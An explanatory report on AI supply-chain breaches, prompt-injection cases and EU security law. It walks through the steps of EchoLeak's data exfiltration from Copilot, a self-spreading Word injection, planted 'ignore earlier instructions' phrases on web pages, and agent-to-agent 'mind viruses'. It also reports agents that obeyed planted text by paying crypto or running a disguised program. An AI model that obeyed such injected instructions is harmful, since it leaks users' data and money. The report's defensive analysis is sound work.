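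1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform on which the company ran AI agents. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform. There the attacker found a GitHub access token (a credential that works like a password) belonging to the organisation's owner, which gave control over all of LiteLLM's repositories.
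3. With that control, the attacker ran automated jobs that stole similar tokens from two engineers.
4. Earlier in the week of the attack, the company had relaxed the rule about the office laptop, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The agent platform used the owner's token to propose changes to code, a task that needs far less authority. This is the same fault as giving an email assistant permission to forward mail when its job is to read mail. The attacker only needed to find the credential the company had given the agents, and did not have to trick the agents themselves.

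The rule requiring two people to approve a release failed because it checked for two tokens, not two people, and one thief had both. Tech Trenches quotes LiteLLM as saying it relaxed the stricter rule for a "temporary push for more frequent releases". IT-Administrator adds that the company wanted two engineers to be able to ship fixes to customers every day.

Early coverage in Help Net Security and IT-Administrator gives a different explanation. Both reported LiteLLM's initial suspicion that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal server, where a coding assistant had left them. LiteLLM has since warned that some statements in its first report were wrong or incomplete, and its analysis of 23 October replaces them.

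| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Credential behind the attack | Publishing key stolen through Trivy | Master key exposed in May and never cancelled |
| Method of release | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | About 45 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official container image | Clean | Malicious under four labels |

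The official container image, which had been safe in March, now contained the malware too. For about two and a half hours, anyone who fetched the image under labels such as "latest" received the malicious version. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were customers of the company's private enterprise registry. Pinning had protected users in March, and the official image helped only as long as the pipeline that produced it was secure.

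The signature proves only that a file came from LiteLLM's pipeline, so a program that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the image. But according to Help Net Security, the pipeline's own records listed the source of the code as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the genuine name, "BerriAI/litellm", doesn't have. A program that compared the recorded source with the expected one could have rejected the image.

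### How much harm the October version did

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0. Martin (2026) writes in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. However, the download count doesn't measure how many users were affected, because a single firm's pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

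The number is more useful for estimating how many installations automatically used the newest version. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. If they were spread evenly, there would have been about 237,000 in the 104 minutes that the malicious package was available, so roughly one download in five was malicious. The rest must have been of other versions, in many cases presumably because the user had pinned one. Downloads vary with the time of day, so this is a rough estimate.

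About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. The malware also tried to copy the AI providers' keys from LiteLLM's gateway databases, although researchers cautioned that this shows only what the attacker wanted. Martin reported that, as of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this version.

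Martin also reports that Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March campaign. The October attacker remains unidentified.

### Replacing stolen credentials

Both attack chains started with a credential that its owner knew was at risk. Aqua replaced its credentials too gradually in March, and LiteLLM left its exposed master key active for 136 days before the attacker used it. Exploiting these failures didn't require a new kind of attack or any knowledge of AI, and better model testing would not have prevented them.

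Replacing a credential means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one, and only the cancellation keeps a thief out. If the thief can still read the place where the new credentials are stored, the owner has to cut off that access first or cancel everything at once. Firms hesitate to cancel everything at once because automated systems stop working until each has its new key. Aqua's few days of overlap would have been a sensible way to avoid this disruption if no attacker had been inside.

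Users of a poisoned package face the same task with less time. The attacker still has the keys after the package is removed, so LiteLLM told everyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key that the computer could reach. A firm that waited until the next morning would have been too late to stop an attacker who began testing keys the same afternoon. For the March malware, which could also install other programs, the security company Sonatype advised that rebuilding affected computers from a clean state might be safest.

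Credentials that expire within minutes avoid part of the problem, since a stolen one soon becomes useless. PyPI offers them through Trusted Publishing, which about 45,000 projects had adopted by November 2025, according to CryptoSlate. LiteLLM used Trusted Publishing in October, but the system could not help once the attacker controlled the pipeline, because PyPI gives a fresh credential to whatever the trusted pipeline runs. The attacker reached the pipeline using long-lived keys from an agent platform and engineers' accounts.

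After the October attack, LiteLLM began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services. In mid-November it stopped signing releases with a stored key, which left attackers one less secret to steal. That change alone would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker did not need to steal the signing key.

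## Flaws in widely used AI assistants: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Drift

Trivy and LiteLLM are tools for programmers, and firms often run their own copies. Office workers more often use AI assistants that one company hosts for all its customers. In January 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make one of these assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak a firm's private data. Microsoft later fixed the flaw for every customer at once. In August 2025 a thief used access tokens from a chat agent called Drift to copy data from hundreds of the firms that used it.

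### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions and drafts text inside programs such as Outlook and Teams. It can read the emails and files its user can read. When the user asks a question, Copilot searches this material and adds what it finds, which may include an email from a stranger, to the model's input. Researchers at Aim Labs used this to build an attack called EchoLeak, now catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how the attack worked in *EchoLeak*.

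1. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions read like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about some internal matter. Copilot retrieves the email together with confidential documents and follows the attacker's instructions.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential data. Another filter should remove links to outside sites, but it misses one way of writing them.
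4. The chat window tries to load the image, which sends out the address and the data in it. The window may load images only from approved sites, but one of those is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. But the theft still depends on the employee using Copilot, so the attacker can't choose when it happens or exactly what it yields.

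Only the second step depended on the model treating a stranger's text as instructions, which nobody knows how to prevent completely. The last two steps relied on gaps in ordinary software, which programmers can close. Willison writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Such attacks work when a system combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, so blocking the way out stops the theft even if the model still follows the instructions in the email.

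### One repair for every customer

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made initial changes in the spring, finished the repair on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not have to do anything.

Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, and all its customers were exposed until it finished, when the repair protected them all. The delay was entirely on Microsoft's side, unlike with the Slammer worm, where it came from owners who hadn't installed an available patch.

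Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the company also said attackers did not access sensitive user data. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was a demonstration on a real product, since only the researchers are known to have used the attack.

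The evidence that no customer was harmed comes from Microsoft, the company responsible for the flaw. Customers would have found it hard to check, because the planted email included instructions for Copilot not to mention it, and an employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. But any stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, so Microsoft was probably well placed to look for traces.

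### A flaw that survived two repairs

Central repair has worked less well against another attack on the same product family. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes how Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document. When Copilot used the document as a source for a new report, it halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the report, which could then infect the next document.

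Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. In early April Microsoft released a new version of the editing feature, which blocked the original wording of the attack but not a reworded version. On 14 July it moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the next day Måløy had got around that fix too, using the newer GPT-5.6. He waited 144 days after his report before publishing and kept the exact wording of the attack secret.

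EchoLeak was probably easier to fix because it relied on an unusual route to get data out. Copilot for Word has to read source documents and write new ones, so Microsoft can't just block the route that Måløy used. It can try to make the model ignore planted instructions, but an attacker then only has to reword them. Gavish (2026) makes a similar point about Google's assistant in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

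Some fixes also depend on customers' settings. Microsoft fixed another flaw Måløy found, which let attackers plant false memories in Copilot, without customers having to do anything. But its fix for a flaw in Copilot for Outlook works only if the customer has switched on a label for email from outside senders. A firm that never switched on the label could wrongly assume that Microsoft had already protected it.

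### The Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from the American company Salesloft. Customers connected it to other services, above all Salesforce, where many firms keep records of their clients and sales. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that let it use the other service on the customer's behalf without the customer's password. Anyone else who obtained the token could usually use the service in the same way.

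Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to investigate. Its findings and Google's own advisory give the following sequence.

1. From March to June 2025 the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems.
2. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.
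3. From about 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
4. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens.
5. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen.

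The best-known count comes from Google's threat researchers, who told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. Many others may have kept quiet or still been checking their records. CyberScoop reports that the group stole data from hundreds of organisations, so the true number is probably much closer to Google's figure than to 22.

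According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said this attack resulted from the compromise of its GitHub account, not a weakness in Drift. The attackers did not manipulate an AI model, and the theft would have worked just as well if Drift had been a simple contact form with the same tokens.

The theft could also have led to others. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. Salesloft could cancel Drift's tokens but not an Amazon key that a customer's employee had pasted into a support record, so each customer had to find and replace such keys itself.

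### What concentration changes

Microsoft ran the Copilot software for all its customers, so it protected them all with one repair. Drift stored its customers' tokens together, which meant that a single break-in exposed every customer, however careful each was with its own passwords. An attacker using EchoLeak would have had to email each firm and wait for somebody to ask Copilot a suitable question, while the Drift thief could start copying data as soon as they had the tokens.

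Drift also benefited from central repair. Cancelling the tokens cut off the attacker's access to all the connected Salesforce accounts on the same day, but this was 12 days after the thefts began. EchoLeak turned out better partly because researchers found it and reported it privately. If criminals had found it first, Microsoft's repair would still have reached everyone, but only after data had been stolen.

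The amount of access each customer had granted also limited the damage. The attacker reached only a very small number of Google Workspace accounts through Drift's email connection. Larsen and colleagues explain that customers had specifically connected these accounts to Drift, and that the attacker couldn't reach other accounts at the same firms.

### Demonstrations against AI agents in July 2026

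EchoLeak showed that prompt injection can work against a major product, but not that criminals use it. When researchers attack their own test accounts, that is a demonstration. When a real attacker plants instructions, that is an attempt, even if no assistant obeys them. Confirmed harm requires a victim who lost something, and few reports about prompt injection identify one.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four of the many attacks demonstrated in July 2026, all within about ten days, and attributes them to one shared flaw. At least one doesn't fit that explanation well. The security company Manifold found that another browser extension could forge a click in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and start a built-in task such as reading the user's Gmail. The assistant's code did not check whether a person had clicked, an ordinary software flaw that an attacker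 could exploit without planting text for the assistant to read. According to The Hacker News (2026), users still had to approve the reading of their mail unless they had switched on "Act without asking" mode.

*Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another July demonstration, in which a phishing link could have led to the creation of malicious agents. Prompt injection was more central to a test of the agent Manus by the security company Salt Labs. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus decoded and ran a disguised program from an email, and warned its user only afterwards. Manus's owner has since fixed the flaw. These cases show that attackers could have compromised the agents in several ways, but not that any attacker did.

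### Planted instructions on public web pages

Attempts at indirect prompt injection are easiest to count on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. After excluding tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in every million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

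| Aim of the planted text | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for an unclear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The categories overlap, so the numbers add up to more than the total. Thirteen instances, less than 0.1%, were attempts to steal data, and nine of those were requests only for the system's own hidden instructions. Another 157, which the table includes under disruption, were attempts to make the AI run commands, for example to delete a database.

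Site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions found in the web archive. Many apparently wanted to keep AI companies from collecting their content. Counting all 15,000 prompt injections as criminal attacks would therefore be a great exaggeration. Few of the injections would have worked. In tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text.

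Google published a separate study of the same public archive in April 2026 and reached similar conclusions. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and messages meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were less sophisticated than attacks that researchers had already published. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the underlying counts, this doesn't show how common they had become.

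The security company Forcepoint found more worrying examples, including instructions for a complete PayPal payment. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought identical templates on several sites pointed to organised tools.

Such searches are much better at finding crude attacks than careful ones. The EchoLeak email was written like a normal business request to avoid the usual phrases, and an archive of public pages contains no private email. An attacker who wanted a bank's documents would have little reason to publish the attack on a website.

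### Criminal tools and attempts

Criminals have started to sell tools for email attacks. In July 2026 *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, described subscriptions from about $150 a month to tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Proofpoint considered these tools experimental and had not seen the email technique used regularly or on a large scale. It suspected that criminals had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still worked so well.

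A low price adds to the systemic risk, because a buyer with no special knowledge could send the same attack to thousands of firms. But the tool may not work as advertised. Proofpoint doubted whether an agent would follow the instructions in one sample PDF, because of where the tool had placed them.

The security company Zscaler found two websites with instructions for AI agents to make payments, one of them a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, worth a few dollars. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that four of 26 models paid in Zscaler's tests. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but never the requested amount. The attempt was real and could have worked, but nobody has identified an agent that paid outside these tests.

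In October 2026, the company Forever Security found a planted file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer, containing instructions for coding agents to install malware and send out login tokens. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The case is stronger evidence than a suspicious website because the file had reached a real user, but it involves one computer, and the company could only guess how the file got there.

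Planted instructions also appear in add-ons for agents. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or a related trick. Because the figure covers only flagged servers, it doesn't show what share of all MCP servers are dangerous, nor does it measure the number of victims.

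By November, little had changed. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports the same about attacks that plant false information in an assistant's long-term memory. Most demonstrations of these attacks had come from researchers. The article also quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who warned that such an attack may leave no malware or stolen password for security tools to find. The shortage of confirmed victims is therefore good evidence against frequent, easily detected attacks, but weaker evidence against a few that are hard to detect.

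### Attacks that spread from agent to agent

An attack that copies itself could turn one successful injection into thousands. In 2024, three Israeli researchers built an early example and named it Morris II, after the Internet worm of 1988. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes how a planted email made a test assistant reveal private data and repeat the email's instructions in its own messages, which spread them to other assistants.

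In August 2026 researchers from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL published a larger laboratory study of what they called "mind viruses". They tested six agents working together on code, and a chain of agents. Each agent kept files between sessions and reread them at the start of the next one. An infected agent could persuade another to copy the virus's instructions into these files.

Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that 88% of attempts to pass on the instructions used one of these permanent files, and that 55% of those attempts infected the next agent. At that rate, an infection would grow if each infected agent tried to infect at least two others, and would die out if each tried only one. In separate tests, the researchers passed four sets of harmful instructions along a chain of 20 agents,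 and all four reached the end. This would be almost impossible if each step had an independent 55% chance of success, so conditions in the chain must have been much more favourable to the attack.

The easiest defence to add, a one-paragraph warning in the agents' standing instructions, almost stopped the spread. The researchers spent 15 rounds adapting the attack to one protected model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and tried more than 150 versions, but none infected more than one agent in a chain. Someone could still find a better version, as Måløy did with Copilot for Word, but a defence that stops most infections can still prevent an outbreak.

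OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, has also found self-copying instructions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that simulated agents had copied an attack into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist such attacks. Måløy's Word attack went further because it spread between documents in a product that people use, but it was also only a demonstration.

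In October 2026, Symantec reported a criminal operation in which an AI agent called Skynet tried to take over a decoy AI system the company had set up. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Skynet searched the internet for AI systems that their owners had left exposed, and used them to steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and look for more systems. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, but Symantec didn't say how many attackers had sent them or how many systems Skynet had captured. This may be the closest criminals have come to a self-spreading attack on AI agents, although its scale is unknown and it depended on exposed systems.

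The best-documented mass harm came from two waves of self-copying malware in May and June 2026. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the first wave compromised more than 170 software packages and the devices of two OpenAI employees. The second wave put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

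Both waves used the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, to keep the malware running on programmers' computers. But the malware spread mainly through the tools developers use to build and publish software, as the Trivy attack had. Anyone who installed an infected package could be at risk, whether or not they used an AI assistant.

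## European Union law on AI security

Microsoft chose when to disclose EchoLeak to the public, and LiteLLM chose how much to publish about its stolen keys. European Union law is replacing some of this discretion with legal duties. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models according to the risk they pose. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and hardware sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, along with the technology companies they depend on.

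Much of this law does not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments were in force by 29 July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| DORA | 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
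| AI Act: Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| CRA: reporting by manufacturers | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| CRA: nearly all other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### Security duties for high-risk AI systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning, model poisoning, breaches of confidentiality and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but its general wording covers hidden instructions that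 change what a system does.

Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Recruitment software that scores CVs is normally high-risk, so its provider will have to protect it against candidates who hide text in their CVs telling the model to approve them. An assistant that reads a firm's email normally isn't high-risk, even if a thousand firms use it. Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to many of the deployments in which a shared weakness could do the most harm.

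For the systems it covers, Article 15 extends beyond the model. According to a recital (an explanatory passage of the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attackers can also exploit the underlying computer infrastructure, and providers should take this into account as appropriate. Such attacks would include those using a poisoned software library.

But the provider may have little influence over the library's maintainers. Under the amended Article 25(4), providers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components, setting out the information and technical access the suppliers will give them. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

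Systems on the market before the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same design, so a vendor could keep selling an old system to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A high-risk product can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the CRA, if the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. The CRA may therefore become the more important security law for many AI products.

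### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Article 55 imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely along the value chain.

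The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. One criterion is the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

The definition's wording about reach and spread fits a weakness shared by thousands of deployments. Its requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities fits less well, because the Gray Swan contests found that attacks that worked on the best models often worked on less robust ones too. A provider could therefore argue that such a weakness is an ordinary security flaw. The Commission could reply that a more capable agent does more damage when hijacked. The definition allows both arguments, but it clearly excludes a weakness in a software library.

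Under Article 55, providers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

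A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Under the security part of its Safety and Security chapter, providers should specify which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. These measures are meant mainly to prevent theft of the model, not attacks like EchoLeak, which used a model to steal a customer's data. Another part of the chapter calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks. These help against users who seek dangerous assistance, but resisting instructions in a stranger's email is a different problem.

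The Code also has less legal force than a technical standard. According to the 2026 amendments, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but Article 55 binds providers whether or not they sign.

The Commission has powers that go beyond the Code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. It can also restrict or withdraw a model.

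### Which AI incidents providers must report

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report these incidents to national authorities. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

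A stolen mailbox doesn't clearly fit this list. The theft could count if it breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but the loss of a firm's trade secrets would be harder to include. For the most capable models, the Code of Practice explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model and gives signatories five days to make an initial report.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date when reporting on high-risk systems began. That is formally correct, but the amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the duty seems to have no systems to apply to.

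Once the reporting duty takes effect, where a company reports will depend on who built the model and who built the system. If one company developed both the general-purpose model and the system, it will usually report to the AI Office. If a start-up builds a high-risk system on another company's model, it will report to a national authority. Companies could therefore report the same weakness to several authorities.

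### Products and reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that can connect to a device or network and is supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. This includes components supplied separately. The CRA excludes products made exclusively for defence and some products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and cars.

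Under the CRA, a product includes the remote processing it needs to work, if the manufacturer developed that processing or is responsible for its development. If an AI company sells a desktop assistant that sends each question to the company's own model in a data centre, that processing is probably part of the product. If users reach the same model only through a website, the CRA probably doesn't apply. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that, under the Commission's guidance, software that customers only access remotely is not a covered product.

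The legal obligations also change if the assistant's maker rents the model from another company. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the guidance separates a product's own remote processing from outside dependencies, which the manufacturer must check with due diligence. The makers of two assistants with the same weakness can therefore have different obligations, depending on how they obtained and packaged the model. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that the guidance is not binding, but authorities are expected to follow it.

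Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the security of the product, such as an attack that could introduce malicious code into users' systems. The timetable is:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
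2. Within 72 hours, it describes the product, the general nature of the problem and any measures that users can take.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within one month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

Each report goes through one online platform to a national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the CSIRT then shares the report with its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. The CSIRT can delay sharing it on justified security grounds.

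The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The CRA gives no deadline in hours for this warning. If the manufacturer doesn't act in time, the CSIRT may inform users itself.

These duties also cover products sold before the law applied. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duties continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, and that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for past attacks.

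### What changes in December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design products securely and repair vulnerabilities without delay. They must support a product for at least five years, unless its expected life is shorter. They must check components from other suppliers, including free ones, and report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever maintains it.

Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The list need only include "top-level" dependencies, the ones the product uses directly. If an assistant uses an agent framework that installs LiteLLM, the list could name the framework and omit LiteLLM.

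Article 13(25) also allows the group of national product authorities to use manufacturers' bills of materials to study how far the EU depends on particular software components, which comes close to measuring a monoculture. The study is optional, and a model that a product reaches over the internet might not appear in those lists. The study could still reveal which libraries thousands of products share before an attacker exploits one.

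The CRA will also require manufacturers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where their risk assessment makes this applicable. This requirement is hard to apply to AI assistants because prompt injection is widely known to have no complete fix. If an assistant's general susceptibility to prompt injection counts as a known vulnerability, a strict reading could keep most assistants that read strangers' email off the market. If only a particular working attack counts, a manufacturer could block one wording of the attack and sell the product while a slightly different wording still works, as happened with Copilot for Word. Authorities will have to find an interpretation between these two, perhaps by considering whether the assistant's permissions keep a successful attack from doing much harm.

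From December 2027, a national authority will be able to require a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a risky product, and the Commission will be able to act for the whole EU in exceptional cases. Article 57 extends these powers to products that comply with every rule but still present a significant cybersecurity risk and threaten, for example, health or an essential service. Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, will also apply only from that date.

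### DORA and critical technology suppliers

DORA deals more directly with many organisations depending on one supplier. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology service contracts and, before signing certain important ones, consider whether they would become too dependent on one supplier. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets use these registers to designate critical suppliers. They consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance and how easily firms could replace that supplier.

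One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes, for example to security or subcontracting. The supplier then has 60 days to agree to follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. The overseer can penalise a supplier that withholds information, but not one that rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

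The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. No company was designated simply as an AI model developer, although Google develops models and all three cloud businesses sell access to them. The authorities therefore oversee a bank's supplier if the bank rents a model through one of these clouds, but not if it buys directly from OpenAI. They update the list every year, so they could add a model developer.

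### Event A: a compromised library

If attackers publish a malicious version of a library that thousands of AI deployments use, as they did with LiteLLM, the attack fits the CRA's definition of a severe incident because it could introduce malicious code into users' systems. This is true even if the library's own code had no flaw. Who must report the incident depends on who maintains the library.

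| Maintainer | Duty to report now | Duty to report from 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Company supplying it commercially | Yes | Yes |
| Foundation supporting it | No | Yes, if the incident affects development systems the foundation provides |
| Volunteers with no commercial activity | No | No |

The CRA calls such a foundation an open-source software steward. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes stewards' and manufacturers' reporting duties together, without a separate date for stewards, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says it will use the platform for stewards "once applicable". The legal text supports the later date, because Article 24, which extends the reporting duties to stewards, is not among the provisions that apply early. Even after that date, a foundation may have no duty to report if attackers steal a volunteer's password and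 upload the malicious version directly to a public package library.

A company that supplies the library commercially must send its early warning to its CSIRT and ENISA within 24 hours. If the company gives the library away and sells a separate business edition, there may be a dispute over whether the free edition is part of its commercial activity. The dispute matters because most users may have the free edition.

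Every manufacturer whose product contains the malicious version may also have to report the incident once it knows of it. The authorities could receive hundreds of reports about one package. From these they could see how widely the damage had spread, which they could not learn from the download counts for LiteLLM. A firm that only runs the library internally is not a manufacturer, so the CRA does not require it to report.

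Each manufacturer warns its own users. If the maker of an email assistant discovers the malware before the library's maintainers do, it must inform the authorities and its affected customers. From December 2027, it will also have to tell the maintainers about any vulnerability it has found in the library. The CRA doesn't require it to tell other companies that use the library. The CSIRT may choose to inform the public about a severe incident when that is necessary or in the public interest.

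An attacker can also move faster than the 24-hour deadline for notifying the authorities. LiteLLM was compromised in March and October 2026. In the October attack, the thief was testing stolen cloud keys within about five hours, so a manufacturer could have met the deadline and still notified the authorities too late to protect those keys. Users need a warning more urgently than the authorities need a report, but the law sets no fixed deadline for warning users.

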